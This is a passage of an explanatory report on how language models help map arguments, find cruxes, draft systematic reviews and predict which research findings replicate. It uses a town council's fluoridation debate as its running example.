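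Scores on one older test show the progress since. The system reads online comments on eight topics, including gun control and nuclear energy, and labels each sentence as an argument for, an argument against, or neither. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (Pietroń, Tomski and colleagues, 2026) reports that early neural networks scored at most 45%, a hybrid that used GPT-4 for the difficult cases scored 68.5%, and GPT-5.2 scored 78.0%. Some of GPT-5.2's remaining errors may be errors in the labels, because the human annotators' agreement, corrected for chance, was only 0.723 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

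Models still tend to miss implied criticism, and they sometimes change their answer when the prompt is reworded. Pietroń and colleagues got typical gains of 2 to 8 points from techniques such as asking the question in four different wordings and taking a vote.

A wider comparison, *ArgBench* (Ajjour, Quensel and colleagues, 2026), ran eleven models on 46 argument tasks. GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, did best overall. The table gives scores for the separate steps. Some scores measure accuracy and others are F1, which combines the share of a system's answers that were right with the share of the right answers it found.

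| Step | Test | Score out of 100 | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting text into claims | Web discussions, exact match required (GPT-4.1) | 21 (F1) | Ajjour and colleagues |
| Splitting text into claims | 42 short textbook arguments, match in meaning | 76 (F1) | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Finding the main conclusion | The same 42 arguments | 92.5 (accuracy) | Pirozelli and colleagues |
| Linking premises to conclusions | The same arguments, where at least two claims matched | 81 (accuracy) | Pirozelli and colleagues |
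| Labelling for or against | Debate websites (GPT-5.2) | 91.9 (accuracy) | Pietroń and colleagues |
| Judging how similar two arguments are | Four grades of similarity (GPT-4.1) | 44 (F1) | Ajjour and colleagues |

The low scores for splitting are partly due to strict scoring, which penalises differences that wouldn't matter to a reader of the map, such as a missing "therefore". Pirozelli and colleagues also ran their pipeline on student essays. It almost never marked exactly the same words as the human annotators, but its F1 rose to about 82 when the researchers counted rough overlaps as matches.

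The model's results for linking claims in those essays are more worrying. Even when the researchers gave it the correct claims, it scored only 23 for finding the links between them. A specialised system from 2022 scored 56, even though it had to find the claims itself. On medical abstracts, which are much shorter, the model scored 52 when given the correct claims. A map of a letter is therefore probably more reliable than a map of a forty-page report. The maps also varied considerably between runs, so Pirozelli and colleagues suggest generating several and keeping the most coherent.

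Merging claims depends most on judging similarity, which is among the models' weaker results. Newer models may do better, but a clerk who uses software to merge two hundred letters should keep every original attached to the merged claim.

### Invented premises

A model reconstructing an argument has the most freedom when it supplies unstated premises. Ryu, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Reconstruction as Supervision for Critical Thinking in LLMs*, reconstructed 3,175 arguments from debate handbooks, newspaper columns, AI-written texts and other sources. On average, about 41% of the premises in the reconstructions were unstated in the original arguments. With a plain prompt, models produced a logically valid reconstruction, one whose premises guarantee the conclusion, between 39% and 81% of the time.

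Ryu and colleagues raised that to 100%. Their system translates each reconstruction into formal logic, has a solver check it, and sends failures back to the model. But anyone can make an argument valid by adding "if these premises are true, the conclusion is true", and the system does this for arguments whose conclusions were never meant to follow with certainty. It is harder to make the reconstruction match what the author meant. On that measure, GPT-5.2 alone, at its highest reasoning setting, won 48.8% of its comparisons with the full system, which is almost even. The judge was another AI model, which had agreed with human judgments 89.5% of the time when tested.

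In some of the diagrams published by Pirozelli and colleagues, the model added the same premise more than once. One source text contains the argument that beavers build clever dams without any culture to teach them, so God must inspire them. The model added the premise that whatever nature and culture can't explain must be God's work, then added it again in different words. For a passage about a burglary, it added four nearly identical versions of the premise that a well-trained guard would have been awake and seen the thieves. Two evaluators had rated the added premises 2.86 out of 3 on average, so ratings like these don't rule out redundant premises.

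Prompting can also steer a model to add premises that complete an argument or premises that undermine it. *Making Implicit Premises Explicit in Logical Understanding of Enthymemes* (2026) describes using DeepSeek v3.2 to write both kinds with the same method. A plausible added premise is therefore poor evidence that the argument's author believes it. A model reading the resident's letter might add "fluoride is harmful", and the council would then rebut something the resident never claimed. The simplest protection is to show the resident the added premises and let them strike any out.

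### Drawing a map or reading one

In *Guided Sensemaking*, Bhatia, Parent and colleagues (2026) propose a system that keeps participants involved in clarifying their own answers. A teacher or facilitator posts a question, and each participant drafts an answer in ordinary prose. One AI agent, the Socratic Guide, responds with questions. In the paper's example, a student writes that collaborative documents are confusing, especially big spreadsheets, and the Guide asks whether the confusion comes from the collaboration or the spreadsheet. The student can't chat back, only revise the draft. This restriction is meant to make people pause before they post.

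A second agent, the Reflector, maps the student's draft and updates the map with each revision. Once the student submits, a third agent, the Curator, adds the contribution to a shared map, groups near-duplicates and keeps links to the original posts. The paper describes a design and a classroom scenario, but reports no trial with students and no accuracy figures for the maps. It leaves learning gains, bias and large discussions to future work.

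The evidence is better for teaching people to draw argument maps themselves. *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding* (Cullen, Fan, van der Brugge and Elga, 2018) studied a 12-week seminar at Princeton. Students met weekly to map arguments from philosophy papers using software, and got individual feedback on problem sets. Their scores on logical reasoning questions from the US law school admission test improved by 0.71 standard deviations more than a control group's. Blinded markers also scored their final essays 0.87 standard deviations higher than those of students from a lecture course.

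Those are large effects for a single course. But the researchers didn't assign students to the seminar at random, so it may have attracted people who were readier to improve. A small class with weekly feedback could also explain part of the gain.

The seminar students did the mapping themselves, a task the Reflector takes over. The result supports asking participants to write and revise their own arguments, as Guided Sensemaking does. It doesn't show whether people reason better after reading a machine-drawn map. A school could find out by having some classes draw maps, some correct a machine's draft, and some only read a machine-drawn map, then giving them all the same reasoning test.

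### Cruxes

Even an accurate argument map can leave a council with sixty claims and no idea which to investigate. Forecasters and people who teach reasoning call a question a *crux* if its answer would substantially change at least one party's view.

The Center for Applied Rationality, a US non-profit that ran reasoning workshops, taught a conversation method called *double crux*, which Duncan Sabien described in a 2017 essay. Two people first state their disagreement as concretely as they can. Each then looks for something that would change their own mind if they learned it was false, and they compare lists until they find a question that would move both. For example, one councillor might be willing to stop water fluoridation if tooth decay hadn't risen in towns that already stopped, and her opponent might be willing to keep it if decay had risen sharply there. The two should then look at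 what happened in those towns, and they don't have to settle other points first, such as their argument about toothpaste.

The method requires people to be honest about what would change their minds, and it doesn't show which of several cruxes matters most. Probabilities help with the second problem. Suppose councillors A and B disagree about U, the event that children's tooth decay in the town rises by at least a fifth within five years of ending fluoridation. They suspect that U depends on C, the event that the county closes its free school dental programme.

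| | Chance of C | Chance of U if C happens | Chance of U if it doesn't | Overall chance of U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| B | 10% | 50% | 5% | 9.5% |

A's overall figure is 40% (half of 60 plus half of 20), and B's is 9.5% (a tenth of 50 plus nine tenths of 5), a gap of 30.5 points. If the programme closes, A moves to 60% and B to 50%, a gap of 10 points. If it stays open, they move to 20% and 5%, a gap of 15. Resolving C therefore removes over half the gap either way. A and B mostly disagree about what the county will do, so they should probably call the county before commissioning another dental review.

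Researchers also measure what one person would learn from a crux, using the *value of information*. The measure starts from entropy, a number for uncertainty that is 1 bit at a probability of 50% and 0 at certainty:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

A crux's value of information is the entropy of the person's current forecast minus the average entropy of the forecasts they'd hold after learning the answer, with each answer weighted by how likely they think it is. For A, that is 0.971 − (0.5 × 0.971 + 0.5 × 0.722), or about 0.12 bits. For B, it is about 0.10. The answers are weighted because a startling event teaches little on average if it almost certainly won't happen. The value of information doesn't measure agreement, though, since A and B can both learn a lot from an answer that moves their forecasts in the same direction and leaves the gap between them unchanged.

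### Searching for the crux on AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction methods, tried this on a much harder dispute. A tournament it ran in 2022 had exposed large disagreements between subject experts and generalist forecasters about threats to humanity. Its paper *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed about the danger from AI. In an adversarial collaboration, opponents work together to find what would settle their disagreement.

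The concerned group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe (human extinction or a comparably permanent disaster) by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The two groups looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and would shift their beliefs the most. Neither group moved much towards the other during the study. By the participants' own numbers, one of the best near-term cruxes would close about one point of the twenty-point gap, compared with at least fifteen of thirty points for C in the council example.

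The two groups were much closer on the chance of severe harm from AI over the next thousand years, including extinction and large falls in population or wellbeing. The sceptics put it at 30% and the concerned group at 40%. So the groups disagreed partly about how soon things could go wrong, and events before 2030 give only weak evidence on that.

The institute also developed *conditional trees* for generating cruxes. An interviewer asks an expert which event in the next few years would most change their view of the final outcome. The expert then supposes that this event has happened and names a later event that would matter next, and so on, with a probability at each branch. For a 2024 report, the institute produced 75 questions by interviewing 21 AI experts and three *superforecasters*, people with an exceptional record of accurate forecasts. Eight superforecasters then estimated how much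 each answer would change their forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100. On average, the tree questions that resolved by 2030 were nine times as informative as popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms. This result is encouraging, but it is weak evidence because it relies on eight people's guesses about how their own opinions would change, and nobody can check the extinction forecast in time to be useful.

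### Asking a model for the crux

Interviews take weeks, so researchers have begun asking language models instead. *CruxBench* (Dai, Piao and colleagues, 2026) gave eight models 293 questions from the prediction market Polymarket, with up to ten news articles on each. For each question, the model had to propose a yes-or-no question that would resolve within a 30-day window and change people's beliefs about the main question. A separate AI system later determined when and how the proposed question had resolved, and the researchers compared the main question's market price over the 24 hours before with the 24 hours after. They gave a score of zero to questions too vague to resolve.

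The best model scored 0.016 bits, against 0.007 for a baseline that picked a random moment. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 beat the baseline narrowly, and the weaker models' scores weren't statistically distinguishable from it. Models that are stronger overall proposed better cruxes, so scores may improve. The test is also harsh, because traders often see an answer coming, so the price may have moved days earlier.

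Reber and colleagues tested whether a model can name the cruxes of its own forecasts. They had models forecast 59 college basketball games, nine times each, and 15 events on the forecasting site Metaculus, about thirty times each. They then compared pairs of forecasts to find factual questions on which the two disagreed. For the question of whether Frontier Airlines would go bankrupt, the model had named in advance, as the crux, whether the company kept enough cash. But if every forecast makes the same assumption about cash, their differences must come from something else, such as how much weight they put on a rival airline's recent bankruptcy.

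To measure overlap, the researchers pooled the predicted and discovered cruxes, grouped the paraphrases, and counted the groups that contained both kinds. For basketball the overlap was 13.4%, compared with 39.2% when the labels were shuffled at random, so the predictions did worse than chance. On Metaculus the overlap was 39.9%, compared with 70.9% after shuffling. Extracting the cruxes from one finished forecast worked better, but for basketball it still recovered only 28.6% of them.

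Most of these models were small and cheap, and on Metaculus the model naming the cruxes wasn't given the web results used in the forecasts. The method also counts a trivial crux the same as a decisive one. Reber and colleagues didn't test whether any of this helps people decide, and two runs of one model may disagree for different reasons than two councillors do. Still, running a question several times and comparing the answers is a better way to find out what a model's advice depends on than asking it to list the key factors, which takes less compute but is much less reliable.

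### Tidy maps of the wrong dispute

People can also misjudge what they disagree about, and then a map of their words will be wrong however well the software works. *Illusion of Alignment* (2026) examines 116 cases from real meetings, confirmed by the participants, in which people appeared to agree but didn't. Only 18.1% came from people using a word in different senses. Most came from differences over criteria, scope, procedure or background assumptions. For example, two councillors can both vote for "a review of the evidence" when one means the dental studies and the other means a public hearing on consent.

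Context outside the text matters too. Cho, Zachry and McDonald (2026), in *How Much Can AI Understand?*, used two studies of experienced Wikipedia editors to model how groups interpret their discussions. Besides the arguments, the editors paid attention to who was speaking and which community norms were in play. The researchers warn that software that selects only the points it rates as important can erase minority views and show more agreement than the group reached. Cheng and Houben (2026), in *Who's Sense is This?*, worry that a group that sees an AI's interpretation early may settle on it before anyone has checked it. They have no data on this yet, but collecting people's own arguments before showing them a map takes little effort.

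Some disagreements can't be resolved by settling the facts. If a resident objects to fluoride because she believes the town has no right to dose anyone, no figure for tooth decay will change her mind. The quickest way to find out is to ask her what would change it. If she says nothing would, the council should stop gathering evidence to persuade her and look for an arrangement she could live with, or accept that it will have to outvote her.

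Disagreements about trust are easy to mistake for factual ones. Two residents may agree that fluoride should go if it lowers children's IQ at the dose in tap water, and so appear to share a crux. But if one trusts government toxicologists and the other thinks they protect the policy, a new government review will persuade only one of them. They would do better to agree on a researcher or method before the results come in. Otherwise each can decide whether to believe the study after reading its conclusion.

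## Summarising a body of research

A *systematic review*, the kind of research summary that doctors and regulators rely on most, also starts with agreeing on a method before the results come in. The reviewers write a protocol that fixes which studies count and what to extract from each. They then look for every study that fits and record each step so that others can repeat or challenge it. In medicine, a review usually takes 10 to 14 months, according to The New Republic's *How AI Is Reshaping Science’s Most Trusted Tool*. IT:U's *The science behind your doctor’s advice can take years* puts the cost at up to nearly 90,000 euros.

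A council clerk with a week to prepare the fluoride briefing will probably ask ChatGPT, Gemini or Perplexity for a "deep research" report instead. The model searches the web, reads some of what it finds, searches again, and writes several pages with links. No protocol fixes what it must include or when it should stop. Xue, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *ReviewPilot* that these tools don't show which papers they rejected or why. If a report cites nine fluoride studies, the clerk can't tell how many others the model found and left out.

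### The question and the search

Medical reviewers usually frame a question by naming the population, the treatment, the comparison and the outcome. "Is fluoridation worth it?" might become "Among children in towns where fluoride toothpaste is widely sold, how much more tooth decay occurs within five years if the town stops fluoridating its water than if it continues?" A language model can suggest such questions in seconds, but a person has to check them, because the model may leave out an outcome people care about or propose a question that an existing review has already answered.

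A formal search uses a query that anyone can run again. ReviewPilot, the system that Xue and colleagues built, lists the concepts a paper must contain and collects alternative terms for each. It joins the alternatives with OR and the concepts with AND:

(fluoridation OR "fluoridated water") AND (caries OR "tooth decay") AND (cessation OR discontinued)

The software runs the query in several databases and saves it with the number of results. An AI search agent, by contrast, rewrites its queries while it searches, and The New Republic reports that such tools can return different studies when someone asks the same question twice. Cochrane, an international organisation that publishes medical reviews, has reproduced guidance under which researchers may use agents such as Elicit to get a first sense of the literature but not for the formal search.

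Searching by meaning can still find most of what reviewers found. In *Evaluating AI-Assisted Systematic Literature Review*, Tang, Cappelleri and colleagues used the titles of 888 Cochrane reviews as queries to look for the 7,532 studies those reviews had included. Their workflow found an average of 95.0% of each review's included studies. Half of the eight researchers work for Elicit and half for the drug company Pfizer. They counted only studies with a DOI, the permanent identifier that publishers give to articles, which old health department reports, for example, often lack.

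### Screening ten thousand abstracts

Suppose the search returns 10,000 abstracts, of which 100 belong in the review. Reviewers describe a screening tool by its *sensitivity*, the share of relevant papers it keeps, and its *specificity*, the share of irrelevant papers it rejects. A tool with 96% sensitivity keeps 96 of the 100 relevant papers and misses 4. If its specificity is 98%, it also keeps 2% of the 9,900 irrelevant papers, or 198. People then read 294 papers instead of screening 10,000 abstracts.

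Those rates are close to the ones reported for otto-SR, a review system from a University of Toronto team. *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (Cao, 2025) compared it with pairs of graduate-level researchers. The screening test used 32,357 abstracts from five published reviews and treated the original reviewers' final decisions as correct. The table also shows scores for data extraction, the next major step in a review.

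| | Relevant papers kept | Irrelevant papers rejected | Extracted data correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| otto-SR | 96.7% | 97.9% | 93.1% |
| Pairs of researchers, same tests | 81.7% | 98.1% | 79.7% |
| Workflow tested by Tang and colleagues | 96.9% | 92.5% | 95.6% |

Developers helped run both tests. The researchers that otto-SR beat may also have known less about each topic than the original reviewers did.

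If specificity fell from 98% to 92.5%, the tool in the example would keep about 743 irrelevant papers instead of 198. Tang and colleagues found that 70% of the papers their workflow kept were relevant, but about 15% of their test abstracts were relevant. If only 1% were relevant, as in the example, only about 12% of the kept papers would be relevant.

Whether four missed studies matter depends on which four they are. Suppose the 96 included studies find that fluoridation prevents an average of 0.30 decayed teeth per child. If all studies count equally, adding four that found no benefit would only lower the average to 0.29. But reviewers give large, precise studies more weight, and if those four carried 40% of the total weight, adding them would cut the estimate to 0.18. Missing four studies also matters when few address the actual decision. If only six of the 100 studies followed towns that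 stopped fluoridating, missing four of them would leave the council with two.

The misses may not be random, either. A tool is more likely to reject a paper whose abstract doesn't mention the key outcome, and authors who found no effect on that outcome may have left it out of the abstract.

A person screening alone has an estimated 13% risk of wrongly excluding a relevant study, so a tool can be useful as a second reader even if nobody would trust it to screen alone. Reviewers can also check a random sample of the rejected abstracts, but finding no relevant studies there is weak evidence that the tool missed none. In the example, the tool rejected 9,706 abstracts, four of them relevant, and a sample of 500 would contain none of the four about 80% of the time.

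Zabaleta and Lin (2026), in *SciLitBench*, checked how many relevant papers AI screening missed in a real review. They screened 42,981 records with a combination of models that had found every relevant record in a small test set. They then read 500 of the 36,816 records the models had rejected and found two relevant ones. They call this 0.4% error rate low, but it suggests that the models missed about 150 relevant papers, compared with the 1,819 that the screening found. The true number could be as low as 20 or above 500, because the estimate is based on only two papers.

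Better instructions are an easy way to reduce these errors. Across the 22 models that Zabaleta and Lin tested, spelling out what to include and exclude raised screening scores by 28.8% over a generic prompt. Adding example decisions gave no overall gain.

### From papers to a pooled result

Reviewers read the remaining papers in full and build a table of what each one did and found. Models extract some of these details much more accurately than others. In SciLitBench, models identified the publication year correctly up to 97% of the time. When they had to classify the methods a paper used, their labels scored only 0.37 for overlap with the researchers' labels, where 1 means identical lists. The strongest models recovered 30% of the evaluation results that people had recorded, and 25% of the studies' limitations.

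These were open-weight models, which anyone can download and rerun, so the best commercial models may do better. *OpenExtract* (Achterberg, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) reports precision and recall above 0.8 for one review in digital health. Tang and colleagues report a higher figure, 95.6%, but it covers methods, participants and treatments, not the studies' results, which the review will pool.

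Reviewers then judge each study's *risk of bias*, meaning the ways its design could have skewed the result. For example, a study that compares a fluoridated town with a richer one without fluoride may be measuring the effect of wealth rather than fluoride. The revised version of *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* includes a test of otto-SR on 345 studies. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, otto-SR's ratings agreed closely with the reference ratings for randomised trials (0.98) and observational studies (0.95), and less closely for studies of diagnostic tests (0.74).

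To pool the results, reviewers usually take a weighted average:

pooled effect = Σ(wᵢ × effectᵢ) / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ = 1 / (standard error of study i)²

Ordinary statistics software does this calculation reliably, so the main risk is entering the wrong numbers. If a model enters a standard deviation as the standard error for an average over 100 children, the figure is ten times too large and the study gets a hundredth of its proper weight. AutoForest, a recent tool, extracts the numbers from uploaded studies, helps the researcher rate the risk of bias, and draws the standard chart of results. Researchers long neglected automating synthesis. *Automation of systematic reviews of biomedical literature* covers 123 automation studies up to 2022, of which 89 were about screening abstracts and only two about synthesis.

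otto-SR's largest test was to redo 12 Cochrane reviews with 146,276 abstracts. Cao reported that this took two days and replaced about 12 work-years. The system found 114 eligible studies where the original authors had found 64. People then checked its output, and the new results became statistically significant in two reviews and stopped being significant in one. So a faster review can change medical conclusions, though the paper is still a preprint. Justin Clark of Bond University in Australia objected that the first version did "only two of the big tasks of a review", as Price (2025), in *AI Slashes Time to Produce Gold-Standard Medical Reviews*, relates. The revision adds risk of bias, but people still have to design the review, run the search and write it up.

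### Reports without a protocol

Deep-research reports are harder to score because they have no list of included studies to compare. Evaluators usually ask experts which answer they prefer. *OpenScholar* (Asai, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that searches 45 million open-access papers, drafts an answer from the passages it finds, criticises the draft and searches again. It followed PaperQA2, also from 2024. Experts preferred OpenScholar's answers to ones written by other experts 51% of the time, and 70% of the time when it used GPT-4o as its model. They preferred GPT-4o's answers without OpenScholar only 32% of the time, and GPT-4o invented 78% to 90% of its citations.

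That is strong evidence for searching before answering, though GPT-4o is an old model now. It is weaker evidence that the answers are complete, because an expert can like an answer without noticing that it leaves out a study. Much less evidence has been published on whether commercial deep-research products find the right studies.

Elicit can now either write a report from a typed question or lead the user through a review, with editable criteria, a reason for each excluded study and supporting quotations. A reporter for The New Republic asked it whether vaccines cause autism, rephrased the question several times, and got the same correct answer each time. But the studies on vaccines and autism agree with one another, and these tools most need testing on questions where studies conflict.

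### Errors behind a tidy summary

ReviewPilot asks its model for a word-for-word quotation to support each extracted value, then marks the value "verified" if the quotation appears in the paper. Xue and colleagues warn that this doesn't establish that the quotation supports the value. For example, a recent fluoride paper might open by stating that fluoridation halves tooth decay, citing trials from the 1950s, and go on to report a much smaller effect. If a tool cited the opening sentence as the paper's finding, the quotation would pass the check. The clerk can catch this by reading the paper's results instead of searching for the quoted words.

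Paywalls can leave gaps in a summary that readers can't see. Margaret Foster, who directs evidence synthesis services at Texas A&M's medical library, told The New Republic that AI "gives you false sense that everything has been searched", when the tools can't reach every database. Even in a formal review, Zabaleta and Lin retrieved the full text of only 1,012 of the 1,819 papers that passed their first screening. ReviewPilot records each paper it couldn't download and keeps values taken from abstracts separate, but a deep-research report may rely on an abstract without disclosing this.

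Some of the papers are worthless, and a screening tool will keep a fake trial if its abstract matches the criteria. People make this mistake too. Systematic reviews had pooled the results of about a quarter of 1,330 trials that journals have retracted. The Living Library's *Will AI speed up literature reviews or derail them entirely?* reports a warning from researchers that AI-generated fake papers could be "an existential crisis for the field". Reviewers can check their list of studies against a database of retractions just before publishing, but this doesn't catch fakes that nobody has exposed.

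Summaries can also hide disagreement between honest studies. Suppose trials from before fluoride toothpaste found that fluoridation saved two decayed teeth per child, and recent ones found that it saved 0.2. "Studies consistently find a benefit" and an average of about one tooth would both be accurate, but neither would help a council deciding whether to fluoridate its water now. Models are more likely to hide such disagreement if they skip dull results. A good safeguard is to make the tool list every study's result and date in a table before it writes any prose.

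### What the evidence organisations allow

Cochrane, the Campbell Collaboration (which covers social policy), JBI (health care) and the Collaboration for Environmental Evidence set standards for reviews of research. Their joint *Position statement on artificial intelligence (AI) use in evidence synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr et al., 2025), published in November 2025, allows reviewers to use AI if they can show that it won't compromise the rigour of the review. People must oversee the AI, and the reviewers remain responsible for the result. They must report any use that makes or suggests a judgement, such as deciding whether a study is eligible or drafting the plain-language summary. The report should name the tool, its version and the date, give evidence that it works, and disclose its limitations and any financial interest the reviewers have in it. Using AI to fix spelling generally needs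 no disclosure.

The organisations also back a longer set of recommendations, Responsible AI in Evidence Synthesis (RAISE), which require different checks for different jobs. Flemyng and Lenkewitz write in *Exploring responsible AI use in evidence synthesis* that it is enough for a person to check and correct AI-drafted text, but a team that uses AI to screen, extract data or assess quality has to test it within its own review. For example, two people could screen the first thousand abstracts by hand and compare their decisions with the tool's. Farhad Shokraneh, who studies review methods at Oxford and Bristol, complained to The New Republic that the guidance is too general for reviewers to know how to follow it.

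It also sets no minimum accuracy. Flemyng writes in *Right tool, right job* that there is no agreement on what counts as "good enough", and that the advice for every tool built on a language model is to proceed with precautions. Cochrane has had to choose its own thresholds for CESAR, a study that will compare AI tools with human-only work across about 15 review updates. It will drop a screening tool that finds fewer than 80% of relevant studies, or one whose 95% confidence interval lies entirely below 95%. These rules for stopping early are fairly lenient. A tool that found 91 of 100 relevant studies would stay in the study, because its interval reaches just above 95%. For data extraction, Cochrane will drop a tool if more than 3% of its entries contain major errors.

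Cochrane picked Laser AI and Nested Knowledge from 48 submissions and says this isn't an endorsement. It expects results in the latter part of 2026. They should be more informative than the developers' own tests, because review teams will use the tools on real work.

### Reviews that stay up to date

Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, even accelerated reviews were often out of date by publication. A *living* review stays up to date because its authors keep adding studies as they appear. Every month, say, they rerun the saved search, screen the new abstracts, extract the data and recalculate the pooled result. AI suits this work well because the protocol already exists and people can check a month's worth of decisions. Clark predicted in 2025 that software would probably be able to add studies to existing reviews within a couple of years, but that it would be longer before software could produce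 a review from scratch. For now, people still need to check the additions.

Reviewers who test for statistical significance every time they update a living review have more chances of a false alarm, so they need a stricter threshold. The AI tool may also change between updates. Zabaleta and Lin tested open-weight models partly because companies can alter a hosted model without users noticing. A living review could then include studies chosen by two different standards. Reviewers can guard against this by keeping a few hundred abstracts with settled decisions and rerunning them whenever the model changes.

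The researchers who warned about fake papers also want a network of continually updated databases, hosted by different institutions. Each would hold the findings of studies on a broad theme, so that many reviews could draw on it. If a journal retracted a fluoride trial, it could be removed from the database once, instead of every review team having to notice the retraction.

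## Predicting which research findings will replicate

Even an up-to-date review can only pool the results its studies reported, and some of those wouldn't appear again if someone repeated the study. Suppose a study of 80 families finds that text-message reminders get children to brush twice a day, and a councillor proposes paying for reminders instead of fluoridating the water. If the council agrees and the result was a fluke, the town will waste money and some children will lose teeth. The best check is a *replication*, which repeats the study with new data, but it could take a year and cost more than the reminders. Researchers have therefore looked for quicker ways to estimate the chance that a finding would replicate.

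### What counts as success

Researchers usually count a replication as successful if it finds a statistically significant result in the same direction as the original. *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (Tyner et al., 2026) reports that 49% of 164 papers passed this test. Across this and twelve other criteria, the success rate ranged from 28.6% to 74.8%. The most lenient criterion pools the new data with the old, so the original result affects the outcome. The strictest requires the original effect to fall inside the replication's margin of error, so a replication can fail by finding a much larger effect.

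The effects were also smaller in the replications, with a median correlation of 0.10, compared with 0.25 in the original studies (0 means no relationship). Journals favour significant results, and a small study often reaches significance only when chance exaggerates the effect. The reminders may therefore work, but much less well than the study of 80 families suggests.

A failed replication doesn't prove the original finding wrong, because the second study can miss a real effect or differ from the first in a way that affects the result. Tyner and colleagues ask how to replicate a 2009 study that used President Obama as its example of a politician. A replication today could use Obama again or the current president, and the two might give different results.

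### Three ways to get a probability

The simplest method is a survey. Organisers describe a finding to researchers, ask each to estimate the chance that it will replicate, and average the answers. If five researchers say 20%, 30%, 30%, 40% and 60%, the forecast is 36%. Some organisers let the researchers discuss the finding and revise their answers before combining them, much as in the Delphi method.

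A replication market is a prediction market whose contracts pay out if a particular finding replicates. A trader who thinks the chance is 50% will buy a one-dollar contract at 36 cents, which pushes the price up. Confident traders can bet more, so they have more influence than they would in an average of everyone's forecasts.

Machine learning models learn from studies that people have already repeated. One kind uses a paper's statistics, such as its sample size, effect size and *p-value* (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no real effect). It learns which combinations went with successful replications, then gives each new paper a score between 0 and 1.

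Another kind of tool predicts replication from a paper's wording. Yang, Youyou and Uzzi (2020), in *Estimating the deep replicability of scientific findings using human and artificial intelligence*, turned each word into a list of numbers that reflects how other papers use it. They combined these lists into one for the whole paper and trained a program on papers with known replication results. The program can only detect wording that was more common in papers that replicated, not whether an experiment was well designed.

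### How often the forecasts were right

Dreber, Pfeiffer and colleagues ran the best-known early test of prediction markets for replication in 2015, on 41 psychology studies that other teams were repeating. The final market price was on the correct side of 50% for 29 of them (71%), and a survey of the traders did worse. *Predicting replicability* (Gordon, Viganola and colleagues, 2021) later pooled four forecasting projects covering 103 findings. According to *Using prediction markets to predict the outcomes*, the pooled markets were right 73% of the time and the surveys 66%.

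These forecasts are useful, but Replication Index's *Predicting Replication Outcomes* (2021) found that simply trusting results with a p-value below .005 did nearly as well as the markets. Yang and colleagues reported that their text program was right 65% to 78% of the time on papers outside its training set and did better than a version that used the papers' statistics.

Some newer results are weaker. *Using prediction markets and forecasting surveys to predict 28 replication outcomes* (Chandrashekar, Viganola and colleagues, 2026) found that replication outcomes had a correlation of 0.43 with market prices and 0.26 with survey forecasts. With only 28 replications, the survey correlation was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

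The largest attempt was SCORE (Systematizing Confidence in Open Research and Evidence), which DARPA, the US defence department's research agency, began in 2019. DARPA wanted automated scores at least as reliable as the best human methods (Social Science Space, 2019). Adam Russell, who conceived the programme, imagined a kind of credit score for science. SCORE drew on 3,900 papers and 865 researchers, and included the replications by Tyner and colleagues.

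SCORE's human forecasters did about as well as earlier ones. Mody and colleagues, in *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science*, compared a prediction market with repliCATS, which used structured group discussion. Both covered 3,000 papers, but the researchers checked the forecasts against only 37 replications. The market was right 73% of the time and the discussion groups 68%. With so few replications, chance could easily move either figure by 14 points. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) gives higher figures, 78% and 76%, but it uses whichever accuracy measure gave each method its best score.

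*Innovations in machine assessment of replicability* (Rajtmajer, Balaji and colleagues, 2026) describes three automated systems, including a market in which software agents traded with one another. The researchers designed the systems to predict the experts' judgements because they had many of those but few replication outcomes. The systems' scores were modestly similar to the experts' scores but did not distinguish findings that replicated from those that failed to.

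Mixing people with software agents may help. Chakravorti and colleagues (2026) found in *Human-AI Collaboration for Estimating Scientific Replicability* that markets with both people and software agents matched or beat all-software markets in most cases, but they tested this on only 30 outcomes.

### An open competition

In 2025 the Center for Open Science, the US non-profit that coordinated much of SCORE, invited anyone to build a better predictor. Teams received the text of each claim, details of the article and its main statistics, and returned a probability that the claim would replicate. The outcomes of the first round weren't public, so they could not have been in any language model's training data.

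The organisers used the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where lower is better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the finding replicates and 0.49 if it doesn't. Always answering 50% scores 0.25, so a tool has to score below that to be useful.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 10 | 15 | 15 |
| Claims scored | 132 | 130 | 41 |
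| Claims that replicated | 52% | 55% | 46% |
| Teams that beat a constant 50% | 0 | 15 | 8 |
| Gap in replication rate between the top-rated and bottom-rated fifths | 4 points | 45 points | 32 points |

The Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge* (2025) covers the first round, when teams had only data from older replication projects. Teams could then train on the first round's outcomes, which may explain some of the improvement in the second round. Even so, the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 2 Results* puts the standard for a viable tool at scores consistently below 0.20.

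The third round tested the tools on unfamiliar claims, drawn from health research instead of SCORE, and fewer of them replicated. According to the Center for Open Science's *Predicting Replicability Challenge Round 3 Results*, 61% of the top-rated claims replicated, compared with 29% of the bottom-rated ones, so the ranking was still informative. But the claims with the very highest scores replicated much less often than their scores implied. The organisers suspect that teams had got used to a higher replication rate, though 41 claims are too few to be sure.

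### Asking a model what the experiment will find

A researcher can also describe an experiment to a language model and ask it to predict the effect. If the model predicts that the reminders will have almost no effect and the paper reports a large one, the town has a reason to want a replication first.

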